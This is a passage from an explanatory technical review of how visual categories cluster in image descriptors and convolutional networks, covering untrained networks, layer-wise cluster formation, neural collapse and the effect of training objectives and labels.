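Visual distance rose with semantic distance over the whole range, but the shape of the curve depended on the background. For full images it rose slowly at first, which Deselaers and Ferrari attributed to closely related categories, such as dogs and horses, appearing in similar places. When the images were cropped to remove the background, the curve rose much faster over this part of the range. Beyond a semantic distance of about 20, where the pairs are mostly of an animal and an artefact, the full-image curve steepened again because animals and artefacts appear in very different environments, while the cropped curve levelled off. Once two categories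 are unrelated enough, the objects themselves look about equally different, and any further increase in visual distance comes from where people photograph them. A descriptor can therefore separate animals from artefacts partly by their backgrounds, such as grass and living rooms.

The full-image curves had a similar shape for colour histograms and for a descriptor that counts how often each of 2,000 typical small patches occurs in an image, so the result doesn't depend on GIST alone.

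### Why a gap in averages is not enough

Deselaers and Ferrari then compared within-class and between-class distance for classes of every breadth. They chose a semantic distance as a cutoff and treated categories closer than the cutoff as one class. A cutoff of 5 groups craft with wheeled vehicles but not with railcars, while a cutoff of 10 groups craft with railcars but not with cats. The average within-class distance was smaller than the average between-class distance for all but the broadest groupings, and they concluded that visual classification between such classes is feasible.

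However, two averages can differ even if the distances behind them overlap almost completely. To measure the overlap in another experiment, they took ten images from each of 102 classes of Caltech101, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, and tested how well the distance between two images predicts whether they belong to the same class. GIST gave an area under the curve of 67.4%. This is the probability that a random pair from the same class is closer together than a random pair from different classes, so guessing would give 50%.

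GIST distance is a weak guide to whether two images belong to the same class. At the threshold where same-class and different-class pairs are misclassified at equal rates, GIST classified 62.8% of pairs correctly. Each test set had 129,795 pairs, of which only 2,295 came from the same class. About 1,400 of those would fall under the threshold, along with about 47,000 pairs from different classes, so roughly 97% of the pairs counted as matches would be false.

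Learning how to weight the 960 numbers hardly helped (67.7%). Looking up each image's 400 nearest neighbours in ImageNet and comparing the categories of the two sets of neighbours raised the figure to 74.7%. But that method uses the labels people gave to ImageNet images, so it no longer measures only what the images have in common.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained convolutional network is also a fixed descriptor, but its filters are random. The easiest way to measure the category information it retains is to train a linear classifier on its activation vectors. According to *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier correctly labels 3.4% of ImageNet test images from about 150,000 raw pixel values and 10.3% from 4,096 features of untrained ResNet-18 networks. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. With 31,568 random features,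 accuracy rose only to 12.2%, whereas a ResNet-18 trained in *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) reached 69.8%.

Designed filters also capture a good deal of category information without any learning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) cites a result for the scattering transform, a fixed multi-layer descriptor, in which the right class was among the five highest-scoring for about 45% of ImageNet images. Random filters look much better when there are ten classes instead of 1,000. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018), the right class was among the top two nearly 90% of the time. That network was sensitive to the background, so some of its success may come from scenery, as with GIST.

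A linear classifier can succeed on classes that don't form clusters, so these figures need to be read alongside measurements of distance. *Categorical Perception* (2020) used an index that compares all within-class distances with all between-class distances, not only their averages. For each possible distance, it subtracts the share of different-class pairs that are closer than that from the share of same-class pairs that are. The index is the largest such difference, so it is 0 if the two sets of distances have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. On ImageNet images, the index stayed flat across the layers of an untrained VGG16. In a trained VGG16 it rose with depth, though the first layers barely differed from untrained ones.

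Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, reported average distances for larger networks. In an untrained ResNet-50, images of different ImageNet classes were 21.06 apart on average and images of the same class 20.67, a gap of 2%. InceptionV3, another convolutional network, also had a gap of about 2%. Average distance is a poor guide to how separable classes are in spaces with this many dimensions, so these small gaps don't show that the classes are almost completely mixed before training. After training, the gaps were still only 3% in ResNet-50 and 1% in InceptionV3, though both networks classify ImageNet well. The previous section's example of two large classes in 1,000 dimensions has a gap of about 2.5%, and a linear classifier separates those classes almost perfectly. Khaitan and Banerjee preferred to compare which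 connections between units carry strong signals for each class. By that measure, the difference between classes grew during training from 0.009 to 0.227 in ResNet-50 and from 0.008 to 0.365 in InceptionV3.

Untrained networks look better when judged by nearest neighbours, at least in an easy case. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with cats and cars, in which an image's nearest neighbour had the same label 62% of the time before training and 78% after, compared with about 50% by chance. The neighbours came from a t-SNE plot, though, which can distort which points are close.

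Researchers disagree about whether single units in an untrained network can respond selectively to a category. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, examined the last convolutional layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' AlexNet with random weights. On average, 250 of its 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. At the test's false-positive rate of one in a thousand, chance would account for at most about 43 units. The face units also responded more to new sets of faces, and less to faces with scrambled parts. Baek and colleagues found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

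Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, set a much stricter threshold and required units to keep their preference on a separate set of images. None of their 20 untrained networks had units that met this standard for faces, bodies and scenes. With a looser threshold, some selective units appeared, but their preferences did not hold consistently on the separate images. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that an untrained AlexNet had some selective units, but substantially fewer than trained networks. The dispute is mostly about where to set the threshold. Even by the generous count, fewer than 1% of units preferred faces, and 961 ImageNet classes had no unit selective for them.

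Untrained networks seem to preserve the structure of an image more than its category. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that the distances between images in a small untrained network matched those in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, better than the distances in a trained network did. The trained network classified 75% of test images correctly and the untrained one 10%, which is chance for ten classes. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained versions of 79 architectures shared some structure, presumably because they all processed the same images, but it differed strongly from the structure trained networks share.

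### Are animals more alike than artefacts?

A direct comparison does not show that natural categories are visually more uniform than artificial ones, although the list of best and worst prototypes suggests that they are. In *Animate Categories Show Higher Cross-Duration Representational Selectivity in Ventral Occipitotemporal Cortex*, Wang and Lu (2026) prepared 32 greyscale photographs for each of four animate categories (human heads, human bodies, animal faces and animal bodies) and four inanimate ones (tools, large artefacts, natural objects and buildings). They calculated the average cosine similarity within each category using two simple descriptors. HOG records the directions of edges in small regions, and Gabor filters measure how strongly striped patterns of a given width and orientation are present.

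Wang and Lu first rescaled every feature to average zero over all the images, so two images chosen at random should have a similarity near 0. The table gives the average similarities within categories.

| Descriptor | Animate | Animate without heads | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Gabor filters | 0.236 | 0.151 | 0.197 |

Images of the same category showed some similarity on both descriptors, but animate and inanimate categories did not differ significantly on either, with or without human heads. The same was true in the early and middle layers of a pretrained ResNet-50. The slightly higher similarity within animate categories came entirely from human heads, whose HOG similarity works out at about 0.36, six times the average for the other three animate categories. Images of tools were also unusually similar to one another. With only eight categories, the test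 could have missed a moderate difference. Wang and Lu had also made the images as comparable as they could in position and composition, which may have removed some of the variation found in ordinary photographs.

A simple and consistent appearance may matter more than whether something is alive. Baek and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how tightly each of their 39 classes clustered in the untrained AlexNet. Classes that clustered more tightly had more selective units (a correlation of 0.59), and no class with a score below 0.036 had any. The classes with the most selective units tended to have simple shapes. Gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers, also had selective units.

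## Where in a trained network do categories form clusters, and how tight are they?

Images group by category far more strongly in a trained network than in one with random filters, but in a deep convolutional network most of this grouping appears only in the last few layers. Doimo and colleagues ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs through a pretrained ResNet-152, a convolutional network with more than 150 layers. In the first 142 layers, they found no clusters that matched single classes. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so new images may cluster less tightly.

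### From light and dark to animals and artefacts

Doimo and colleagues searched each layer for peaks in the density of the images, without using the labels. The raw pixels had two large peaks, which roughly divided light images from dark ones. The early layers removed this division, which is little use for telling a cat from a car. The first layer alone replaced about 80% of each image's nearest neighbours, and by layer 34 only one peak remained. Layer 34 also had the most extreme hubs, with the ten most frequent images appearing in almost half of the 90,000 neighbourhoods.

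Two large peaks appeared again at layer 97, but now one held mainly animals and the other mainly artefacts. They lasted until layer 142, where they still contained 97% of the images.

The division was rough, however. Its adjusted Rand index against the true division into animals and artefacts rose only to 0.22. For two groups of equal size, this index is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images in the right group, so 0.22 corresponds to about 73% of images, compared with 50% for guessing. The index for the 300 individual classes was still about 0, so at this depth the peak an image belonged to gave hardly any idea of its class.

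### The last dozen layers

After layer 142 the two peaks broke up, and peaks for groups of similar classes tended to appear before peaks for single classes. At layer 145 there were peaks for certain arachnids (wolf spiders, harvestmen and ticks), four-wheeled vehicles (beach wagons, convertibles and minivans) and a few dog breeds (Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows). By layer 148 some single classes, including iPods, piggy banks and beer bottles, had their own peaks, while birds, ships and buildings still formed broader groups. From layer 152 there was about one peak per class. Over these layers the adjusted Rand index for the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55.

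Nearest neighbours changed just as abruptly. At layer 142, neighbourhood overlap with the labels was 0.10, so on average three of an image's 30 nearest neighbours were of its own class. By the end of the network the overlap was 0.72, or about 22 of the 30. Before layer 142, neighbourhoods had changed slowly. Adjacent layers shared about 95% of their neighbours, and in the middle of the network it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. Layer 142 alone replaced 45% of neighbours, and layer 151 replaced 39%.

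Individual images varied widely around these averages. At layer 151, some images had almost no neighbours of their own class, while for others almost every neighbour was of their own class. Doimo and colleagues compare the process to nucleation, in which a liquid begins to freeze around a few small seeds while the rest is still liquid.

Six networks of different depths from the ResNet and VGG families showed the same pattern. In each one, the overlap stayed near zero for many layers and then rose sharply towards the end. The final overlap varied between networks, as did their accuracy.

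The jump depends on the images as well as the network. Doimo and colleagues also trained ResNet-152 on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Even in the raw pixels, 78% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its label. This overlap reached 1 by the third of the network's main blocks. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the overlap rose earlier and more smoothly than on ImageNet. With only ten classes, the overlap expected by chance is higher, and the network has fewer levels of grouping to form.

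*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* describes a similar sequence in a Vision Transformer, a non-convolutional network that divides an image into patches. But the peaks formed more gradually there and were already present in the middle of the network. The same work found a matching order during the training of ResNet-152. Animals and objects separated first, and the peaks for narrow classes developed later.

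### The tree of categories in the last layer

The clusters in the last layer, which outputs the category scores, are not isolated from one another. Between two density peaks there is a saddle, the point of highest density on the border between their clusters. The higher the saddle, the more images lie between the two clusters. Doimo and colleagues built a tree by joining the peaks with the highest saddles first.

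In the animal part of the tree, the broadest split separated mammals from other animals. Dogs, reptiles, birds and insects formed recognisable branches below that split, and among the dogs, similar breeds had the highest saddles between them. Doimo and colleagues wrote that the tree reproduced biological taxonomy "to an astonishing degree", and attributed this to related animals having similar bodies.

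The labels were used to train the network but not to build the tree. In ordinary training, each label identifies only the correct class, not which other classes are related to it. If the network had learned only what it needed to predict the labels, a keeshond could lie as far from a chow as from a minivan.

The last layer also still separated animals from artefacts, even though the adjusted Rand index for this division had fallen back to 0. The index is low whenever the clusters are much narrower than the categories. If 300 classes formed perfectly separate clusters and half of them were animals, the index would be only about 0.007.

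### Why some measures show gradual change

Earlier studies of the same kinds of networks had found much smoother change from layer to layer. Many of them used linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), which measures the similarity of two layers on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts the average vector in each layer, takes the inner product of every pair of images, and measures how well the two resulting tables match. Doimo and colleagues applied it to ResNet-152 with 50 classes and found that similarity to the output rose steadily from the early layers onwards.

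An idealised case shows how both results can be right. Suppose a middle layer records only whether an image shows an animal or an artefact, apart from a little random scatter. The last layer makes the same division and also separates 150 classes of animal and 150 of artefact. Suppose too that the broad division accounts for only 10% of the variance in the last layer, and that the other 90% is spread evenly over the 298 further directions needed to separate the classes. The linear CKA of the two layers is then:

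0.1 ÷ √(0.1² + 0.9²/298) = 0.89

The two layers look almost the same by linear CKA, although only about one in 150 of an image's neighbours in the middle layer would share its label. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so one broad division can outweigh hundreds of fine ones.

Doimo and colleagues checked this explanation with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of images that are very close together. The jump reappeared when they defined "close" narrowly enough, and it became smoother as they widened the definition. So broad structure builds up over much of the network, while the fine structure that places an image among others of its class forms only in the later layers.

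### Between a cat and a dog

Another kind of experiment, adapted from research on human perception, measures how a network treats images that lie between two categories. People can tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they can tell apart two versions of "ba", even when the physical difference between the sounds is the same. Psychologists call this categorical perception.

*Categorical Perception* gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in a network. A small change in an image can change the correct answer near the border between two categories but not well inside one, so a classifier needs to detect small changes mainly near the borders. The theory expresses this as a quantity to be minimized, the average over images of how uncertain the category is divided by how sensitive the layer is to small changes. This quantity stays low if the layer is most sensitive where the category is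 most uncertain. The layer's activation space should therefore be stretched at the borders and compressed inside the categories.

The test used a small network with six convolutional layers, trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. It classified about 95% of new photographs correctly. A separate image generator, trained on different data, produced a series of 28 pictures that changed step by step from a dog to a cat, then another cat, then another dog, and back to the start. One series showed faces and another showed whole bodies. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between adjacent pictures.

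In the first convolutional layers, the distances mostly followed differences in the pixels. The largest step came where a tongue appeared, which has nothing to do with the difference between cats and dogs. In the last convolutional layers, the distances peaked clearly where the picture changed between cat and dog, but pictures within a category were still distinguishable. In the last hidden layer, the distances reflected almost nothing except the change of category. Neither the tongue nor the change from one cat to another had a visible effect.

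This is good evidence that the late layers discard differences within a category, but the network had only two categories to learn. For a wider test, the researchers used the categoricality index described in the previous section, calculated from images kept out of training. In VGG16 trained on ImageNet, the index rose modestly in the middle convolutional layers and much more in the last ones. It was highest in the two fully connected layers that follow, where every unit receives input from the whole image. The index rose similarly with depth in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The clustering in late layers therefore extends to images outside the training set.

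### Neural collapse

In its most extreme form, this compression would leave no differences within a class at all. This is neural collapse, and Papyan and colleagues found that networks move towards it when training continues long after they classify nearly every training image correctly. They described four properties of it, all concerning the penultimate layer and the scores calculated from it:

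- NC1, variability collapse. The activation vectors of all training images of a class converge on their class mean.
- NC2, equal spacing. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest possible.
- NC3, alignment. The weights that the network uses to calculate a class's score come to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
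- NC4, nearest mean. The network assigns each image to the class whose mean is closest.

With three classes, the means lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1).

No wider spacing is possible, because the squared length of a sum of vectors can't be negative. For C vectors of length 1, it equals C plus the sum of the cosines for all C(C − 1) ordered pairs, so the average cosine must be at least −1/(C − 1). If all the cosines are equal, each must also be at least this large. For 1,000 classes the limit is about −0.001, so the class means are almost at right angles.

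Papyan and colleagues also proved that this arrangement is the best one for avoiding errors, assuming that each image equals its class mean plus random noise and that the class means cannot exceed a fixed length. When the noise is very small, nearly all errors are confusions between the two closest classes, so the best arrangement makes the smallest distance between any two means as large as possible. The equally spaced arrangement does this. They also proved that, for the usual ways of choosing the final weights, NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2.

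Their evidence came from 480 models, covering three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets. Each model trained for at least 300 passes through its training images. In their plots, the measures of all four properties moved towards collapse as training went on. Accuracy on new images usually improved a little in this late phase, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet it fell for two of the three networks, from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet.

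If a network collapsed completely, all training images of cats would have the same activation vector in the penultimate layer, so that layer would contain no information about whether a cat was black or white, asleep or awake. Categories would also be equally spaced, so cats would be exactly as far from dogs as from cars. Equal spacing would make a tree like the one Doimo and colleagues found impossible, so their tree is a sign that a normally trained ImageNet network has not collapsed completely.

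### How far ImageNet networks collapse

NC1 differs greatly between datasets. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read its values from plots that Papyan and colleagues had published. NC1 ended at around 0.0001 for MNIST but remained above 1 for ImageNet, even though the ImageNet models had trained on only 600 images per class, about half the usual number.

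A value above 1 means that images within a class vary more than the class means do, on average over the 999 directions in which the class means can differ.

Even classes whose members are widely scattered can be easy to separate in a space with this many dimensions. If the within-class and between-class variances were equal in all 999 directions, NC1 would be about 1, but a boundary halfway between two class means would be about 22 standard deviations from each mean.

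Other measures also show that much of the variation in ImageNet networks is within classes. Kornblith and colleagues found an R² of 0.35 for the standard training objective, which means that about 65% of the variance in the penultimate layer on training images was within classes. Zhu and colleagues used the ratio of a class's spread to the length of its mean vector. They cite an average of 0.33 for ImageNet from an earlier study, and they measured 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST. ImageNet classes therefore keep a substantial spread, while MNIST classes shrink almost to points. The ratio does not measure how far apart the classes are.

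Features also vary more within classes that the network often gets wrong than within classes it usually gets right. Zhu and colleagues report a ResNet-50 that correctly classified every test image in its best class but only 16% in its worst. The class means are also unevenly spaced. In an earlier study they cite, the final weights for different classes had nearly equal lengths, as neural collapse predicts, but the angles between them were wider for the easy classes.

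Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons why ImageNet networks do not collapse. One is the difficulty of the task, which depends on the number of classes, the number of images and the complexity of what they show. The other is ordinary training practice. Engineers usually stop training when accuracy on new images stops improving, long before full collapse could develop. They also crop, flip or recolour the training images at random, which adds variation within each class. Papyan and colleagues did neither, so collapse was more likely in their networks than in most networks in use.

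### Images the network has not seen

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse of activation vectors only on training images, so Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether the vectors for new images collapse too. They distinguished strong collapse, in which every new image's vector lands on the point for its correct class, from weak collapse, in which it lands on one of the class points but possibly the wrong one.

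Hui and colleagues argued that strong collapse can't be a general property of training. Neural collapse is supposed to occur whatever the size of the training set. If strong collapse did too, even a network trained on ten images would place every new image on the right point, and its activation vectors would yield a perfect classifier, or at least the best one the data allow. Weak collapse avoids this problem, but it would require a network to map endlessly varied new images to a few exact points, which they considered unlikely for standard networks.

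They then trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five datasets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the training error was zero and the training objective was close to its minimum. They measured collapse by dividing within-class variance by the variance between class means. On training images this ratio usually fell close to zero, though it did not always do so on CIFAR-10 and some other datasets. On new images it levelled off well above zero in every case. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed neither strong nor weak collapse on new images.

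Hui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With more training images, the clusters of new images became tighter and those of training images became looser. A VGG network trained on clothing photographs gave the same result. Training stopped at the same low value of the training objective for all these networks, so with unlimited training the clusters of training images might have become as tight in the larger sets as in the smaller ones. Still, a very tight cluster of training images is poor evidence that new images of the category will fall within it.

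Hui and colleagues also point out that if new images did collapse completely, a network would lose all information about narrower categories within each class. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two classes, animals and objects, with five kinds in each. After a complete collapse, every image would have one of only two activation vectors, so no classifier using those vectors could name the right kind more than 20% of the time.

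Earlier layers seem to collapse less. In a preliminary experiment with a fully connected network and 1,000 MNIST digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the layer before it later and less, and the first layer least. This fits the order in which class structure appears in ResNet-152, although the experiment was far smaller and followed the layers over training time.

### Collapse at ordinary training lengths

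Networks in ordinary use train for less time than these experiments require. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on two sets of photographs, Waterbirds (classed as land birds or water birds) and CelebA (celebrities classed as blond or not blond). They had expected neural collapse to explain why these networks rely on misleading cues, such as the water behind a bird.

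They found no strong evidence of collapse. NC1 fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. At the end of training, its value on new images was within a factor of ten of its value on training images. Having only two broad classes does not by itself cause collapse, at least when each class contains such varied photographs.

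The exact NC1 values in this study are hard to compare with those in other studies. Most studies average each feature over all positions in the image before measuring NC1, but Hill and colleagues used all 100,352 numbers in the layer, which are 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. Without averaging, two similar birds in different parts of the picture can have quite different activation vectors, which may add to the spread within a class. The matrices for a layer this size would take up 150 gigabytes, so Hill and colleagues estimated NC1 from a small number of random vectors.

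Together with the work of Hui and colleagues, the result suggests that the large gap between training images and new ones develops mainly during long training on easy datasets. With ordinary training, neither group collapses, and the clusters of training images may be a reasonable guide to those of new images.

### The spread that remains

Even when the distances within a class have almost vanished, the small remaining differences may have some structure. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, examined how the units of a layer vary together across images of one class. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers, randomly split each class's training images in half, and calculated the correlations between units separately for each half. They then compared the strongest links in the two halves, which should be nearly the same if the class has a stable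 pattern of variation.

The table shows NC1 in the last hidden layer before and after training, and how many times larger the difference between the two halves became.

| Dataset | NC1 before | NC1 after | Growth in difference between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.25 | 0.004 | 81 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.85 | 0.002 | 242 times |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 21.3 | 0.034 | 61 times |
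| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 14 times |

On all four datasets, the images of a class moved much closer together while the pattern of their remaining differences became less stable. Both can happen because a correlation ignores the size of a variation. Two units whose activations rise and fall together by 0.001 can be as strongly correlated as two whose activations do so by 1. Once the large, shared differences within a class have gone, what remains could be mostly noise, which would differ from one half of the images to the other. The CIFAR-100 result also shows that collapse can occur with a hundred classes, at least with 500 training images per class and very long training.

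Part of the effect came from units that did not respond to some classes at all. After training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer, depending on the dataset, gave no output for any training image of a typical class. Most of these units still responded to images of some other class, so classes differed partly in which units they left inactive. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto removed the units that were inactive for many classes, the pattern weakened but persisted on three datasets. On CIFAR-100, only 161 of 4,096 units remained, too few for a reliable result. The researchers did not test convolutional networks, in which the spread within ImageNet classes is much larger and could include differences a person would recognise, such as pose or background.

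## Does the clustering come from the images or from the training labels?

Category clusters in a pretrained network are tightest in the last few layers, which are closest to the labels, so the clusters may come from the training labels rather than the images. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer, and training adjusts the network until the correct class gets the highest score. A photograph of a tabby cat gets a high tabby score if its activation vector points roughly in the direction of the tabby weights, so a simple way to score well on every tabby is to give them all similar vectors. Using the clusters as evidence that the photographs share visual features would then be circular, because the network was trained to separate the classes whether or not the photographs have much in common.

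The objection is serious because networks can learn classes whose members have nothing in common. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that networks can fit completely random labels on several collections of small photographs. One such "class" might contain a frog, two trucks and a ship. Hui and colleagues point out that a network could collapse every class of training images to a single point and still classify new images at random. A tight cluster of training images alone is therefore not evidence that its members share visual features.

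### The same labels with different training objectives

If the images alone determined how tightly a class clusters, the details of training should make little difference. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the same ImageNet photographs and labels with nine objectives (the quantities that training minimises), using eight networks for each. The standard objective, softmax cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error sets a fixed target score for the correct class and a target of 0 for all others. The other six modify softmax. For example, label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1, dropout switches off random units of the penultimate layer during training, and cosine softmax uses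 only the angle between an image's vector and a class's weights.

The table gives the class separation (R²) in the penultimate layer and the accuracy on new ImageNet photographs. The last three columns show how well a linear classifier recognises kinds of food, models of car, and breeds of cat and dog from the same layer, without further training of the network.

| Objective | R² | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
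|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Normalised scores | 0.517 | 77.8% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Penalty on final weights | 0.572 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Penalty on scores | 0.601 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
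| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across training objectives, ImageNet accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, but the share of variance within classes ranged from about 15% to about 65%. The photographs were the same each time, so most of this difference in how tightly the classes cluster must come from the objective.

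A further experiment varied one setting of cosine softmax, the temperature. The score for a class is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the class's weights, divided by the temperature. At a higher temperature, the images of a class must therefore cluster more tightly for the network to classify them with the same confidence. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0 with all 999 wrong classes. For the network to give the correct class a probability of 99%, the image needs a similarity of only 0.12 with that class's weights at a temperature of 0.01, but 0.92 at 0.08. If two images of the class deviate from the weights in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other will be roughly the square of these numbers, or 0.01 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

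The results followed this pattern, with R² rising from 0.24 at the lowest temperature to 0.77 at the highest. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, the clusters became tighter, with R² rising from 0.56 to 0.77, but ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6% and accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

Across the nine objectives, networks with tighter clusters also tended to perform worse on other datasets. The rank correlation between R² and average accuracy on eight such datasets was −0.93. This is probably because a network tightens a class by discarding differences between its members. ImageNet has only a few classes of car, and if all convertibles receive nearly the same vector, a classifier can't tell one model of convertible from another. Kornblith and colleagues describe such features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

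Two of their results support this explanation. Of the 37 breeds in the pets dataset, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and on this dataset slightly tighter clusters did no harm or even helped a little. When they trained a new linear classifier to recognise the original 1,000 classes from 40,000 photographs, the networks with tighter clusters did better and the standard softmax networks did worst.

However, the training objective mattered only near the end of the network. Networks trained with different objectives were very similar, as measured by linear CKA, for about the first two thirds of their layers. All the networks in the table, even those with the loosest clusters, were trained with the same class labels, so the experiment can't show how much clustering would remain without labels.

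### Rangoli, microscopy and roads

A more direct test uses categories that the labels leave out, such as the rangoli floor patterns in the study by Ponde and colleagues. For each category, they averaged the penultimate activation vectors of 100 images and divided the result by its sum, so that its entries added up to 1. They called this average pattern Q the category's activation blueprint. They rescaled each image's own vector in the same way to get a pattern P, and measured how far it departed from the blueprint by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

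D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k) ÷ Q(k))

The sum runs over all units k in the layer. If the blueprint for a layer of two units is (0.5, 0.5), an image with the pattern (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.02 and one with (0.9, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.37. An image whose pattern matches the blueprint exactly has a divergence of 0. Doubling all of an image's activations doesn't change its divergence, which depends only on their proportions.

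Images of cats, dogs and cars each diverged least from their own category's blueprint. ImageNet's labels name breeds and types, such as tabby or convertible, so the similarity among cats of different breeds goes somewhat beyond what the labels required.

Like rangoli images, microscope images are not an ImageNet class and diverged from their own blueprint much more than the familiar categories did. The networks also scattered the images in both categories across many classes. The most common prediction for each category covered 22% of rangoli images and 15% of microscope images in ResNet-50, and 14% and 12% in MobileNetV2. The five most common predictions covered 37% to 63% of the images in these categories, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars.

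This is weaker evidence for the circularity objection than it looks, for several reasons. The comparison of predictions favours the familiar categories, because Ponde and colleagues first merged the individual breeds and car types into broad groups. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so the predictions for dogs would also have been scattered without this merging.

Some categories are also more varied than others. Cats share a body plan, while one rangoli may be a red flower and the next a white grid. Images in a more varied set would probably differ more from the set's average in any network, trained or not. The study did not include a control for this. Measuring the same images with an untrained network or a simple descriptor such as GIST would have shown how much of the difference does not depend on training.

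Images in a category can also diverge strongly from its blueprint and still share a family resemblance. In the family AB, BC, CD, DA from the first section, the blueprint puts a quarter of the activation on each of four units, while each member puts half on each of two. Every member therefore has a divergence of 0.69, yet all are far closer to the blueprint than the outsider EF is. Four identical images would each have a divergence of 0. The divergence within a category measures how uniform it is, but to find out whether the category forms a cluster, we also need to know how far away other images are.

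As the first section described, the same method showed a difference between Turkish and Indian roads but hardly any between standing and sleeping cats. For these comparisons, Ponde and colleagues used 200 images of the base category so that the test images were separate from those in the blueprint. They suggest that ImageNet training doesn't require a network to separate cats by pose, whereas road scenes differ in several ways that its features may already capture. This seems plausible and fits the idea that labels teach a network what to ignore. But the Indian and Turkish photographs came from different datasets, probably with different cameras, while all the cat photographs came from one. Differences between datasets could also affect the finding that cats lie closer to dogs than to cars, since the cats and dogs shared a dataset and the cars came from another. Ponde and colleagues call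 their findings indicative and not conclusive.

### Unfamiliar categories on a larger scale

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) give a clearer answer in a much larger study, *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They used networks trained only on ImageNet and several standard clustering algorithms to group the images in 26 datasets, without using the datasets' labels. They then compared the groups with the labels using adjusted mutual information. Like the adjusted Rand index, this measure is about 0 for random groups and 100% for a perfect match, but it is better suited to classes of unequal size.

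The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50, averaged over the algorithms. The last column covers three methods of training without labels, described below.

| Images, and what the labels name | Raw pixels | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) | 2% | 2% | 70% | 44–47% |
| Indoor and urban scenes (10 types) | 6% | 4% | 58% | 50–52% |
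| Birds (555 kinds) | 3% | 2% | 40% | 21–29% |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 16% | 13% | 62% | 76–78% |
| Satellite photographs (10 types) | 21% | 22% | 66% | 68–76% |
| Tumour tissue under a microscope (32 types) | 13% | 14% | 26% | 30–43% |
| Faces (1,000 people) | 4% | 2% | 8% | 11% |
| House numbers (10 digits) | 2% | 1% | 6% | 3–12% |

Satellite photographs are about as different from ImageNet's images as rangoli is, yet the network's groups matched the photographs' labels at 66%, three times as well as groups based on the pixels. ImageNet's labels, such as those for cats and convertibles, can't have produced these clusters directly, so training on ImageNet must have given the network features that also happen to group types of land.

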